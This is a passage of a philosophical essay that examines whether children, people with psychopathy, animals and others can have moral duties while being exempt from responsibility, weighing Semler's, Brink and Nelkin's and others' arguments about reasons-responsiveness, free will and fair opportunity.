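Darwall's principle does not settle the matter either, because its implications depend on what counts as an excuse. Suppose that only facts about the occasion count, such as a threat or a mistake. If an exempt agent shoves somebody and no such fact applies, the principle implies that the agent is blameworthy if the shove was wrong. Exempt agents are never blameworthy, so the shove was not wrong. This reading rules out exempt wrongdoers, but a defender of the Complex View has no reason to accept it, since whether there can be such wrongdoers is the point in dispute. Suppose instead that being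 exempt counts as an excuse. Then the shove can be wrong, because acts of its kind would be blameworthy if an agent without the exemption performed them, and the principle is compatible with the Complex View.

Strawson and Darwall would both resist the idea of a wrongdoer who is exempt from responsibility. Strawson thinks that when we exempt someone, we stop seeing him as subject to moral obligations. But people might stop making demands on an agent who still has duties because continuing would be useless or unkind. Darwall argues that we can't intelligibly hold someone responsible who is unable to hold himself responsible. But to conclude that such an agent has no duties, we must already accept that agents who can't be responsible can't have duties. A convincing case of an exempt agent who does wrong would therefore be a serious problem for the Simple View. Young children and people with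 psychopathy are the most familiar candidates.

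## Can someone have duties and still not be responsible for breaking them?

Jen Semler argues that they can, mainly from examples that include a fictional man with a serious learning disability, children old enough to know that hitting is wrong, people with psychopathy and, more tentatively, some animals. She thinks these agents can do wrong but can't be accountable for it. An example refutes the Simple View only if the agent really has duties and is exempt from responsibility, not merely excused.

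### Semler's two kinds of moral agent

Semler calls an agent a *deontic moral agent* if its acts can be morally wrong. ("Deontic" means relating to duty and permission.) A *responsible moral agent* is a deontic moral agent that can also be accountable for the wrong it does. Semler thinks that some deontic moral agents are not responsible. These include children, most of whom become responsible as they grow up, and some adults who never do.

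Semler credits Michael McKenna with a similar distinction. In a 2012 book, he treated morally responsible agents as a subset of moral agents. She does not take on his further claims about how being a moral agent relates to being a moral patient, but adds a longer defence of the distinction and an account of the capacities behind it.

A deontic moral agent must be able to act intentionally, meaning that its behaviour comes from its beliefs, desires and intentions. This excludes hurricanes and ceiling fans, but not lions. A lion that kills a gazelle acts intentionally, yet hardly anyone thinks it does wrong. Semler explains this by saying that the lion has no concept of wrongness, so she also requires a deontic moral agent to have moral concepts.

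Following moral rules is not enough to show that an agent has these concepts. Semler imagines a toddler who shares his toys only because other children will then play with him, and who would refuse to share if that got him more playtime. One common test for having a concept is being able to combine it freely with others. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. By this test, a child who has the concept *wrong* can entertain the odd thought that it is wrong to share and fine to hit.

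For Semler, having duties requires less than being responsible does. Both require intentional action and moral concepts, but responsibility also requires responsiveness to moral reasons and an understanding of why acts are wrong. She doesn't claim that the first two conditions are enough for having duties, so she can't infer that a child has duties just because the child meets them. Only her examples support that conclusion.

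Semler requires moral concepts because she thinks it would be unfair to hold agents to moral standards if they had no concepts for making sense of them, but this reason may also cause trouble for her view. Wallace appeals to fairness too, but to explain who can be to blame. A defender of the Simple View can say that if it is unfair to hold the lion to a standard it can't make sense of, it is just as unfair to hold a person to a standard whose point he can't see, so he has no duty either. Semler could reply that it can be fair to expect someone to comply even when it would be unfair to blame him afterwards. That is plausible for a ten-year-old, but it means that we can't tell from fairness alone where duties begin.

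### Lennie

In John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, Lennie is a very strong farm worker with a serious learning disability. He loves to stroke soft things, and he kills mice and a puppy by handling them too roughly. Near the end, he strokes a woman's hair, panics when she screams, and breaks her neck. Semler, who takes the example from McKenna, notes that Lennie knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. She concludes that his acts are wrong but that he is not responsible for them.

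Lennie doesn't mean to kill anyone, though. An ordinary man who accidentally killed someone in a panic might also have at least a partial excuse. Readers who pity Lennie instead of blaming him may be responding partly to the accident, not only to the kind of agent he is.

It is also unclear how well Lennie understands that he has done wrong. Much of his distress comes from fearing that George, the friend who looks after him, will be angry and won't let him tend the rabbits on the farm they hope to buy. If this is all that "a bad thing" means to him, he resembles the toddler who shares his toys to get more playtime, and by Semler's own standard he has no duties. If he understands more, her verdict that he did wrong is more convincing, but so is the idea that he might be very slightly to blame. A better example would have Lennie hurt somebody on purpose, knowing that he shouldn't, but then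 far fewer people would be certain that he bears no responsibility.

### Children

We expect children to follow basic moral rules, but we don't hold them responsible in the way we do adults. Semler says that when a schoolgirl called Suzie punches a classmate, the punch is wrong even if Suzie is not yet a responsible moral agent.

There is some evidence that children acquire moral concepts early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts how Elliot Turiel, in the 1970s, began testing the view of the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg that for young children a wrong act is little more than one that adults punish. He asked children about two sorts of misbehaviour, one that included hitting another child and one that included wearing pyjamas to school. He asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at a school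 with no rule against it. Most children distinguish the two sorts by their fourth birthday. They say that pyjamas would be fine if the teacher agreed, but that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts. So the four-year-old who rams the man on his way to the shops may already meet Semler's standard, although philosophers dispute whether Turiel's questions identify moral judgments.

It is harder to show that a child of this age can't be responsible. Shaun Nichols cites evidence that children don't understand guilt until they are about seven. He uses it against Allan Gibbard's theory that judging an act wrong is judging that guilt and resentment would make sense. His reason is that four-year-olds seem to judge acts wrong without having the idea of guilt. The evidence might also help the Complex View. If accountability requires the ability to hold oneself to account, as Darwall thinks, a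 five-year-old might have duties and not yet be accountable. But a child can feel an emotion before she understands it, just as she can be jealous of a new baby without knowing what jealousy is. So evidence that five-year-olds don't understand guilt doesn't show that they can't feel it.

Nailer takes nearly the opposite view of small children. He argues that they become moral agents in a basic sense, open to praise and blame, at around eighteen months, when they can first have desires about other people's mental states. He places the more demanding ability to be guided by moral reasons at three and a half or later. His account does not give the Simple View what it needs, because it does not show that very young wrongdoers are responsible in the sense of accountability. By blame he means only a negative attitude towards someone for acting out of ill will or indifference, and we could have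 this attitude to an eighteen-month-old without thinking it fair to demand that she answer for anything.

When a child is older, people are more certain that the act was wrong but less certain that the child is blameless. The philosopher Mark Rowlands discusses Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, two ten-year-old English boys who abducted, tortured and murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993. Rowlands thinks their motives were evil even though they were too young to be responsible. In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Nicolas Delon replies that a court did hold the boys responsible, presumably in part because of their motives. A conviction doesn't settle whether they were morally responsible, but many people share the court's view. The features that make it so clear the boys did wrong, such as their planning, also make it harder to say they bore no blame.

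Someone might object that calling a child's act wrong is only a way of teaching her. On this view, Suzie did nothing wrong, but if we talk as though she did, she will grow into someone who can do wrong and will mostly avoid it. Semler answers that Suzie is a made-up example, so two adults who agree that her punch was wrong aren't teaching anyone. We also call it wrong when a person with psychopathy attacks somebody, even if we are sure he will never learn from being told so.

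This is a good answer to the claim that *each* such remark teaches someone. Delon suggests a subtler possibility, that the practice as a whole exists because it turns children into members of the moral community. Particular remarks about Suzie might then belong to a teaching practice without teaching anybody. But even if this is why we have the practice, the remarks can still be true, just as the times tables are true even though schools drill them for educational reasons.

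So it is reasonable to accept that Suzie did wrong. But a defender of the Simple View can accept this too and add that Suzie is a little to blame, which is a problem for Semler.

### Do people with psychopathy know right from wrong?

Psychologists usually assess psychopathy with a checklist developed by Robert Hare. People who score highly tend to be superficially charming, manipulative and impulsive, with little empathy or remorse. Psychopathy comes in degrees, though there is a conventional cut-off for diagnosis. Semler argues only that if people with psychopathy know which acts are wrong but can't appreciate moral reasons as other adults do, they are deontic but not responsible moral agents. She thinks it would be strange to say that such a person does nothing wrong when he hurts someone, but also strange to hold him fully responsible.

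Much of the debate about what people with psychopathy know comes from a small experiment by the psychologist James Blair (1995), who used a version of Turiel's task. He compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders, all imprisoned and charged with murder or manslaughter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the non-psychopathic offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopathic offenders responded to moral and conventional transgressions in the same way. Neil Levy inferred that people with psychopathy see hurting someone as no more wrong than double-parking, and that there are grounds for not holding them responsible at all. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett concluded that psychopathic offenders who don't understand the difference between moral and conventional transgressions are not moral agents.

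But Blair's results are weak support for these conclusions. As *Psychopaths and blame* points out, the psychopathic offenders he studied tended to say that *no* transgression would be acceptable, even with permission. They treated talking in class like hitting, whereas Levy's interpretation would lead us to expect them to treat hitting like talking in class. As prisoners, they may also have condemned everything in order to seem reformed.

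In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to reduce this kind of strategic answering by giving 109 imprisoned offenders a forced-choice version of the task. They found that an offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, though some individual components of psychopathy helped to predict it. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong.

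Other tests have also found only small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In some studies, participants said whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. In others, they said which reasons they thought most relevant to a moral dilemma. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions and 0.10 with less developed reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the first and about 1 per cent in the second. However, these tests may not measure what matters here, because willingness to sacrifice the one person was counted as unusual, and many moral philosophers would make the same choice.

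Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, reports newer evidence for the other side. Experiments measured how prisoners reacted, in under a second, to words for moral wrongs such as "murder". In prisoners low in psychopathy, the words automatically triggered negative responses. In those high in psychopathy, this response was much weaker or absent, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong infers that people with psychopathy can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. He thinks their acts are attributable to them, because the acts express their characters, but that these people are not accountable for them.

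This is consistent with the study of 109 offenders, since someone could sort wrongs correctly without reacting to them. But a missing reaction is weak evidence of a missing ability. Sinnott-Armstrong compares his method to research on implicit bias, which finds that many people sincerely believe in racial equality but have conflicting automatic reactions. We don't usually conclude that these people can't appreciate why discrimination is wrong, let alone that they aren't accountable when they discriminate.

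Even if he is right about appreciation, his conclusion could help either view. He says that people with psychopathy use moral language in "inverted commas", as a tool for manipulating others or fitting in. If they don't really make moral judgments, they may lack moral concepts, and then by Semler's standard they have no duties. Victor Kumar thinks they partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments", which would suit Semler better if a partial grasp is enough for duties. But Heidi Maibom thinks that people with psychopathy are responsible, because they know that there are norms against what they do and that breaking them can bring penalties. Manuel Vargas and Nichols similarly note that we think it appropriate to blame people even for breaking conventional rules.

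In *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, Baxter thinks Blair's experiments are too weak to support an argument about responsibility, so he relies on a broader picture of psychopathy as an inability to see other people as valuable. He argues that people aren't responsible for failing to act on reasons they can't recognise as reasons, and that people with psychopathy can't recognise reasons that come from other people's needs and interests. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, doubts that anyone fits this description. He argues that people use the same general capacity for judgment on moral and other questions, so it is hard to see how moral judgment alone could be impaired. But a merely possible person would be enough to refute the Simple View, so philosophers can also argue about an imagined person whose psychology they stipulate.

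Suppose again that a man knows the moral rules but can't see why other people's pain should matter, and that he stabs someone. Most people would say that he wronged the victim, not that the victim was merely unlucky, like someone mauled by a tiger, and Semler can fairly count this as support. But most people would probably also blame the man. Baxter says that he has trouble telling what his own intuitions are about whether people with psychopathy are responsible, and that the people he has spoken to seem to have the same trouble. The example therefore strongly supports the claim that the man has duties, but gives much weaker support to the claim that he can't be responsible.

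### Animals that act for moral reasons

On a busy highway in Chile, a vehicle knocked a dog unconscious. Another dog weaved through the traffic and dragged it to safety. Rowlands uses cases like this to argue that some animals are moral subjects but not moral agents. By this he means that they act for moral reasons but are not responsible for what they do.

As Delon reconstructs the argument, a dog presumably can't think "suffering is bad", but it can be distressed by another dog's suffering. Rowlands thinks this distress would be misguided unless the suffering really were bad, and in this sense the emotion tracks a moral truth. If the emotion moves the dog to help, the dog has acted for a moral reason. Responsibility requires more, because a responsible agent must understand what it is doing, what is likely to follow and how to evaluate the consequences.

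Even if Rowlands is right about all this, his claim is about motives, so he has not described an agent with duties that it can't be responsible for breaking. It may be good of the dog to rescue its companion, but it doesn't follow that the dog would have done *wrong* by staying on the pavement. Semler thinks that most animals lack moral concepts and so can't do wrong, though she allows that any animals that have them would be deontic moral agents. Rowlands's dog acts without moral concepts, so by Semler's standard it can't do wrong.

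Delon objects to Rowlands on other grounds, drawing on Nomy Arpaly's theory of responsibility. On this theory, people deserve praise or blame for how much concern their actions show for things that matter morally, whether or not they think of those things in moral terms. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person. But if Huck doesn't need to judge that he is doing right, it is unclear why the dog should need to. Arpaly herself denies that dogs can respond to moral reasons, because they can't grasp things like respect for persons. Rowlands can't say this, since he thinks the right emotions are enough. So Delon thinks Rowlands's animals must be either more responsible or less moral than Rowlands suggested.

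This dilemma depends on Arpaly's kind of theory, as Delon acknowledges. Rowlands could reject the theory and insist that responsibility requires understanding, but he would then have to explain why. Delon ends up leaning towards a compromise in which we can appraise an animal's character, calling a dog brave or an orca cruel, without demanding that it answer to us. The animal's conduct would then be attributable to it, but it would not be accountable. This separates two kinds of responsibility, but the Complex View requires an animal that has duties and is not accountable for breaking them.

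Some animals may have duties, but the best argument that they do doesn't support the Complex View. Dorna Behdadi argues that dogs and related species learn norms for playing together and communicate about breaches in something like the way people ask for and offer acknowledgement. On Behdadi's view, this makes them accountable to each other. If so, a dog that broke a duty to its playmate by playing too roughly would also be responsible to that playmate for breaking it.

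### From one stolen dog to a whole class of agents

Semler also argues from the case of an ordinary agent, Kanav, who is coerced into stealing a dog. She reasons that if Kanav can do wrong once without being responsible for it, there could be an agent that is never responsible for the wrong it does.

A defender of the Simple View will say that Kanav's act counts as wrong because he is the kind of agent who can be responsible, even though he isn't responsible this time. Semler finds this implausible because it would make the capacity for wrongdoing depend on a more sophisticated capacity, for responsibility, even when the agent isn't using it. She prefers to say that adults have both capacities, and that in cases like Kanav's they act purely as deontic moral agents.

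But the two views disagree about whether wrongdoing requires a less sophisticated capacity than responsibility, so Semler can't assume here that it does. Nor does Kanav act much like a child. He probably understands why taking the dog is wrong, feels terrible about it and gives the dog back as soon as he can. He still has all the abilities that make him a responsible agent, but he has no reasonable alternative. And some things that can happen in any single case can't happen in every case. Any banknote might be a forgery, but the notes ever produced in a currency couldn't all be forgeries, because there would be nothing to forge. Wrongdoing without responsibility might likewise be possible only if there are agents who can be responsible.

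A different example would improve the argument. Suppose a woman takes a new medicine, and for one evening she still knows that hitting people is wrong but can't see why their pain matters. She slaps her brother. Unlike Kanav, she has temporarily lost an ability that responsibility may require. If she did wrong but is not to blame, it is hard to see why it should matter how long the effect lasts. Someone who had been this way from birth would then also do wrong without being to blame, and would be the kind of agent Semler describes.

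A defender of the Simple View now has to deny one of the judgments about that evening. They could say that the woman was to blame after all, because she knew that she shouldn't hit him, or that for a few hours she had no duty not to. The second answer seems hard to believe, but perhaps only because we know her as someone who has such duties every other day of her life. That explanation isn't available for the person who has been like this from birth. So the improved argument avoids the jump from excuses to exemptions, but relies on much the same intuitions as the example of the man who can't see why pain matters.

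### Could duties and responsibility grow together?

The most promising reply to Semler is to accept that all these people do wrong and hold that they are all partly responsible for it. Semler answers, fairly, that a distinction can be real even if its boundary is vague, as with day and night. She adds that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas being open to moral assessment does not. An act can be right in some ways and wrong in others, but she thinks it makes no sense to say that an agent is *partly* the sort of thing whose acts can be right or wrong.

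Even if having duties is all-or-nothing and responsibility comes in degrees, it doesn't follow that anyone has duties and no responsibility at all. You either pay income tax or you don't, and some people pay much more than others, but everyone who pays it pays something. In the same way, a child might become open to blame as soon as her acts can be wrong, with the amount of blame starting near zero and rising as she grows up. To refute the Simple View, Semler needs an agent who has duties but no capacity for responsibility at all.

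A child might also acquire duties one at a time. A four-year-old who knows that hitting hurts can have a duty not to hit, but she can't have a duty to keep a confidence until she knows what a confidence is. Delon quotes David DeGrazia as saying that the range of a being's responsibility depends on which rules of conduct it can understand, including roughly what their point is and what follows from breaking them. If duties have the same range, each new duty would bring some responsibility for breaking it. This would fit Strawson's remark that our treatment of young children is a constantly shifting compromise between managing them and holding them to account.

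The proposal faces a problem when a young child does something seriously wrong. Suppose a five-year-old deliberately pushes a baby down the stairs, knowing that it is wrong. The wrong seems very serious, but she seems to deserve little blame, if any. A defender of the Simple View can reply that the seriousness of the wrong depends on what happens to the baby, while the blame depends on how well the child understood what she was doing. That is sensible, but it concedes that someone can understand enough to have a serious duty and far too little to deserve serious blame. The defender then needs a reason to deny that someone could understand enough to have a duty but too little to deserve any blame. How parents behave doesn't settle this, because a father who is cross with his daughter and makes her apologise might be blaming her slightly, or he might be training her to be someone people can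 blame.

For children, the idea that duties and responsibility grow together seems at least as good as Semler's account, and it explains why people become more willing to blame children as they get older. It works less well for the imagined man who can't see why anyone's pain matters. He may know the moral rules better than any ten-year-old and predict the effects of breaking them as well as his neighbours do. He has some parts of ordinary moral ability in full and lacks another completely, so he isn't simply at an early stage of the development that children go through. If he has duties, the Simple View implies that he is to blame for breaking them despite what he lacks, and defenders of the Complex View must explain why the missing part would make it unfair to blame him at all.

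## What could responsibility require beyond the capacity to hold duties?

Anyone who thinks that an agent can have duties without ever being to blame for breaking them should be able to say what the agent lacks. Philosophers have suggested a fuller ability to respond to reasons, an understanding of why acts are wrong, free will, a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, and a normal personal history. To support the Complex View, a candidate has to pass both parts of a test:

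> (a) An agent cannot be responsible for harm without it.

> (b) An agent can hold duties without it.

A sense of humour fails (a), because many people without one are to blame for things. The ability to act on purpose passes (a) but fails (b), because nothing without it has duties. It is part of the capacity to hold duties, so it does not support the Complex View. A candidate must also be something that can be lacked permanently, because the Complex View is about exemptions, not excuses.

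Part (b) is harder to apply, because the capacity to hold duties could be defined thinly or thickly. On the *thin* account used here, an agent has a duty to avoid an act if it knows the act is wrong and can avoid it. The *thick* account adds that the agent must see what makes the act wrong and be able to avoid it for that reason.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The most influential account of the abilities behind responsibility is in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They argue that an agent is responsible for an act only if the mechanism, or process, that leads to it is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Ordinary deliberation is one such mechanism.

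*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) explains that responsiveness has two components. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons, and *reactivity* is the ability to turn them into choices and acts. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. If you would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, you are receptive to at least one reason. But if you would not have seen a price of $6 million that way, the way you recognise reasons would be unintelligible, and it would be doubtful whether you were responsible for buying the ticket. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the reasons an agent would recognise as sufficient in different situations form an understandable pattern, and that some of them be moral reasons.

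They require much less reactivity. The agent need only recognise a sufficient reason to act differently, and act on it, in one possible situation where the same mechanism operates. They think this is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that an agent who can act on one reason can act on any. They also want weak-willed people to count as responsible. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the desire to steal, but gives in. If responsibility required him to act on every sufficient reason, he would not be responsible for the theft.

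Alfred Mele objected to Fischer and Ravizza's theory with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone if his house had been on fire, because he fears fire even more than going out. That one possibility makes him reactive by their standard, so their theory implies he is responsible for staying at home.

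Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept this result because they want to distinguish Fred from someone with a truly irresistible urge, who is not responsible. But they add that being responsible for an act doesn't make a person blameworthy for it, and they are not inclined to blame Fred. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, think Fred has too little control, because they see no reason to assume that someone who can overcome a fear to escape death can also overcome it for anything less. They think a responsible agent must *regularly* recognise sufficient reasons and act on them. The two pairs disagree less about Fred than they seem to, since none of them thinks he deserves full blame.

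Whether Fred's case helps the Complex View depends on whether he had a duty to go. Suppose he had promised his daughter he would go. If being "able" to go means only that he would go in some possible situation, he had a duty to go, even though it would be unfair to blame him for breaking it. If it means that he could have gone in his actual circumstances that day, when there was no fire, he probably had no duty to be there, though he may have had a duty to warn her.

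Fred's problem affects only one part of his life, so he is not exempt from responsibility in general. But a woman's will could work like this with every moral reason. She agrees that she should return a borrowed coat, visit her sick brother and stop shouting at her children, but she would do these things only if her life depended on it. She knows which acts are wrong, and she would avoid each of them in some possible situation. If this is enough for her to have duties, regular reactivity passes both parts of the test. If duties require more dependable control, regular reactivity fails (b).

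Brink and Nelkin say that people like Fred are not responsible, "or at least not fully responsible". As with children, partial responsibility would not refute the Simple View. In *Capacity and Culpability*, a thesis on criminal law, Manwaring (2019) argues that incapacities reduce culpability by making people less able to conform to a norm. On this view, someone who has lost most of an ability may still have the duty but deserve less blame. This would establish the Complex View only if someone could lose enough of the ability to deserve no blame at all, yet keep enough of it to have the duty.

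Todd and Tognazzini describe a different problem. Tony slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. He can see other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he can't see yours that way. He recognises most reasons and sometimes acts on them, so Fischer and Ravizza's theory seems to imply that he is responsible. Todd and Tognazzini think he isn't, because he couldn't have recognised the reason he had not to slap you. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony's pattern of recognition is too odd to be understandable. But then he would not be responsible for slapping another person, Jessica, either, even though he sees that her pain matters.

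One way to repair the theory is to require that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against the act. This makes receptivity more demanding but doesn't settle whether Tony had a duty. Tony is also otherwise normal, with a single blind spot. Todd and Tognazzini mention a version in which he is blind to every reason based on pain, which makes him resemble the imagined man who knows the moral rules but can't see why anyone's pain matters. If he needs to know only the rules to have duties, then receptivity to the reasons behind them goes beyond the capacity to hold duties.

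Real gaps in receptivity to reasons are rarely clear-cut. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* argues that some autistic people might meet all of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be responsible for a range of actions. Autistic people distinguish moral from conventional rules at least as well as others do, but the paper cites evidence that they have more trouble imagining possibilities that nobody has spelled out. In one experiment, participants predicted where a character would look for an object that someone had moved while she was away. Among those who had passed a test of counterfactual reasoning, 44 per cent of the autistic participants answered correctly, compared with 76 per cent of the control group. In a later experiment, stating the character's false belief outright improved the autistic participants' performance.

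At most, this suggests that some people sometimes have an excuse. A man who doesn't realise that a remark will humiliate his colleague may be less to blame for making it, whether he is autistic or just new to the office. Once somebody explains the problem, he can be to blame if he makes the remark again. It is also doubtful that he had a duty to avoid a harm he couldn't have anticipated. So the evidence doesn't identify people who have duties but can never be responsible.

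### Understanding why an act is wrong

Jen Semler thinks that to be responsible, an agent must be capable of moral understanding as well as of responding to moral reasons. It must be able to know that its act is morally significant and why, and to see how different moral reasons relate to one another. The philosopher Alison Hills describes this sort of understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining in your own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. If a friend whose judgment you trust tells you that a joke is cruel, you can know that it is cruel without understanding why.

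Criminal lawyers draw a similar distinction in the insanity defence. Brink and Nelkin point out that the M'Naghten rule, which English judges laid down in 1843, concerns whether the defendant could *tell* right from wrong. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state criminal law, also excuses defendants who lack substantial capacity to *appreciate* that their conduct was wrong. A defendant might be able to repeat that killing is wrong without appreciating that it is.

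Semler applies her requirement to Huckleberry Finn. She accepts Arpaly's claim that Huck responds to moral reasons when he protects Jim, but denies that he is praiseworthy, because he doesn't understand the reasons well enough. She thinks it makes sense that Huck, a teenager, is not yet a responsible moral agent. Many readers will find this hard to accept, since his decision seems more admirable for going against everything he has been taught. But even if he deserves praise, understanding might still be necessary for blame.

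The joke example suggests that responsibility doesn't always require moral understanding. Suppose you tell the joke anyway, in front of the people it mocks. You can't defend yourself by saying you knew it was cruel but didn't understand why. Semler can reply that you have the *capacity* for moral understanding but didn't use it or needed more help. To test her view, we need someone who lacks the capacity altogether, such as the man who can't see why pain matters.

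If Manwaring is right about why incapacities reduce blame, this man's problem may not excuse him. When he knows that stabbing people is wrong, he can comply without understanding the reason, like the visitor who takes off her shoes at the temple. His lack of understanding will lead him astray in unfamiliar situations, where he has no rule to go by and can't work one out. But in those situations he doesn't know that the act is wrong, so even on the thin account he has no duty to avoid it. He can therefore comply with whatever duties he has, so duty and responsibility seem to go together after all.

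Semler could answer that understanding matters for another reason. When we blame someone, we want him to see what he has done to another person, not just to comply next time, and this man will never see it. That may be a good reason to think that blaming him is pointless, or even that he is not an appropriate person to blame. But Darwall would say that a moral *demand* also presupposes someone who can appreciate the reason for it. For her answer to help the Complex View, Semler has to explain why blame requires understanding when the duty does not.

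### Would losing free will leave any duties to break?

Derk Pereboom argues that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame, because factors beyond our control ultimately produce everything we do. But he thinks we can still say that cruelty is bad and try to persuade people to stop. If we can also say that cruel people break their duties, then everyone is the kind of agent the Complex View describes, one who has duties but is never accountable for breaking them.

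Ishtiyaque Haji thinks that duties are in just as much trouble. Haji (2009), in *Control Requirements of Deontic Anchors*, maintains that acts can be right, wrong or obligatory only if the agent has alternatives. *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* bases the argument on two principles, that "ought" implies "can" and that what you ought not to do is the same as what is impermissible. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Applied to it, the argument goes roughly like this:

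1. If it was wrong for you to do something, you ought not to have done it.
2. If you ought not to have done it, you were able not to do it.
3. If determinism is true, nobody is ever able to do anything except what they actually do.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody ever does anything wrong.

*Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* adds that blame is then threatened too, assuming that a blameworthy person must have done something impermissible or believed that she had. It also argues that justifying punishment without appeal to blame doesn't avoid the problem, because those justifications have moral presuppositions of their own. If this is right, free will passes (a) but fails (b), which fits the Simple View.

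Haji's full position goes further than these four steps. Coffman's *Luck's Mischief*, a review of Haji's 2016 book of the same name, sets out two premises. The first is that if you shouldn't do something, you can both do it and refrain from doing it. The second is that you can't intentionally do something if you can't stop believing you shouldn't do it and can't acquire any motivation to do it. Together they imply that a devoted father who could never bring himself to hurt his baby has no duty not to hurt it.

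Elzein (2020), in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, argues that Haji needs the principle that "ought" implies "able not to", and that we have little reason to accept it. Rejecting it would let the father keep his duty, but it would not restore any duty that somebody breaks. If a man could not avoid hitting his baby, "ought implies can" is enough to show that he broke no duty. People would have only the duties they fulfilled. This might still technically count as a Complex View, since people would have duties and never be responsible for harm, but it would be an odd one because there would be no blameless wrongdoers.

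In a 2014 book, Pereboom replies by suggesting that even if determinism rules out the "ought" that demands a specific act from a specific person, another "ought" recommends what it would be good for the person to do. We can tell the man that he ought not to have hit his baby, meaning that it would have been much better if he hadn't and that he should aim to be different. But a duty is a requirement, and a recommendation probably can't bind anyone in the same way. Haji himself allows that acts could still be morally good or bad if determinism were true. To hold that people would still break duties if determinism were true, Pereboom would need to reject "ought implies can" or adopt a weaker reading of it.

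Brink and Nelkin reject step 3. Like Wallace, they deny that a deterministic past is an impairment. They think a person could have done otherwise, in the sense that matters for blame, if she had the general abilities and the opportunity and nothing impaired them at the time. On this view, determinism removes neither blame nor duty, so again it does not separate the two.

Someone might also be to blame without having broken a duty. Harry Frankfurt described cases in which a person acts for his own reasons, but someone else would have made him do the same thing if he had wavered. Suppose a man decides to poison his neighbour's dog, unaware that a scientist would have taken control of his brain if he had begun to change his mind. The scientist never needs to intervene. The man seems to be to blame even though he couldn't have done otherwise, but "ought implies can" seems to imply that he had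 no duty to spare the dog. Blame without a broken duty would contradict both the Simple View and the Complex View. Haji argues in a later book that blame, like duty, requires the ability to do otherwise, according to *Obligation and Responsibility*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Brink and Nelkin say that the man keeps the relevant ability because nobody actually interferes with it.

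So the dispute about free will supports the Complex View less than it first appears to. It supports the view only if something removes our ability to deserve blame but not our ability to do what we ought to do, or if we can have duties we cannot fulfil.

### A fair chance to do the right thing

H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, thought that we should punish people only if they had normal capacities for obeying the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". Brink and Nelkin extend this idea to moral blame. On their theory, a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing consists of normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the ability to tell right from wrong and the ability to act accordingly. Situational control is the absence of outside pressures, such as serious threats, that would make it unfair to expect someone to do the right thing.

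Robbers might threaten a woman's brother to make her drive their getaway car. As with Kanav, a terrible enough threat might justify what she does. But according to Brink and Nelkin, if the threatened harm is less bad than what she helps the robbers do, yet still more than we could expect someone to resist, she does wrong and has an excuse. She is *able* to refuse, so "ought implies can" gives us no reason to deny that she has a duty to refuse, but she doesn't have a fair opportunity to do so. That lack of opportunity is a more promising basis for the Complex View than a complete lack of free will, because it doesn't require anyone to have a duty they can't fulfil.

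The driver has only an excuse, but Brink and Nelkin argue that there is no sharp difference between excuses and exemptions. Dehydration can cause a short spell of dementia that removes responsibility for almost everything a person does while it lasts, and a phobia may last a lifetime but affect only a few choices. They conclude that an exemption is just an excuse that covers a lot of what a person does and usually lasts a long time. If so, and if people with excuses can do wrong, it is natural to think that exempt people can too. This argument is better than Semler's inference from the single case of the stolen dog, because it gives a reason to think that the length of the condition doesn't matter.

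But it has implausible results if we apply it to every lasting lack of competence. A lion lacks normative competence all its life, and nobody thinks that it does wrong but is excused. At some point a lack of competence has to remove the duty as well as the blame. Brink and Nelkin's theory is about when wrongdoers are to blame, so it doesn't specify where that point is. A defender of the Simple View can say that duties end exactly where responsibility does.

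Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, objects that he can't see what fair opportunity adds to competence and situational control. If it adds nothing, it isn't a separate candidate. Competence is largely the same as responsiveness to reasons, and situational control varies from one occasion to the next, so a lack of it normally produces excuses. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's version of the theory can't account for how ignorance of wrongdoing affects culpability. This too is mainly a problem about excuses, since a fully competent person may not know that a particular act is wrong.

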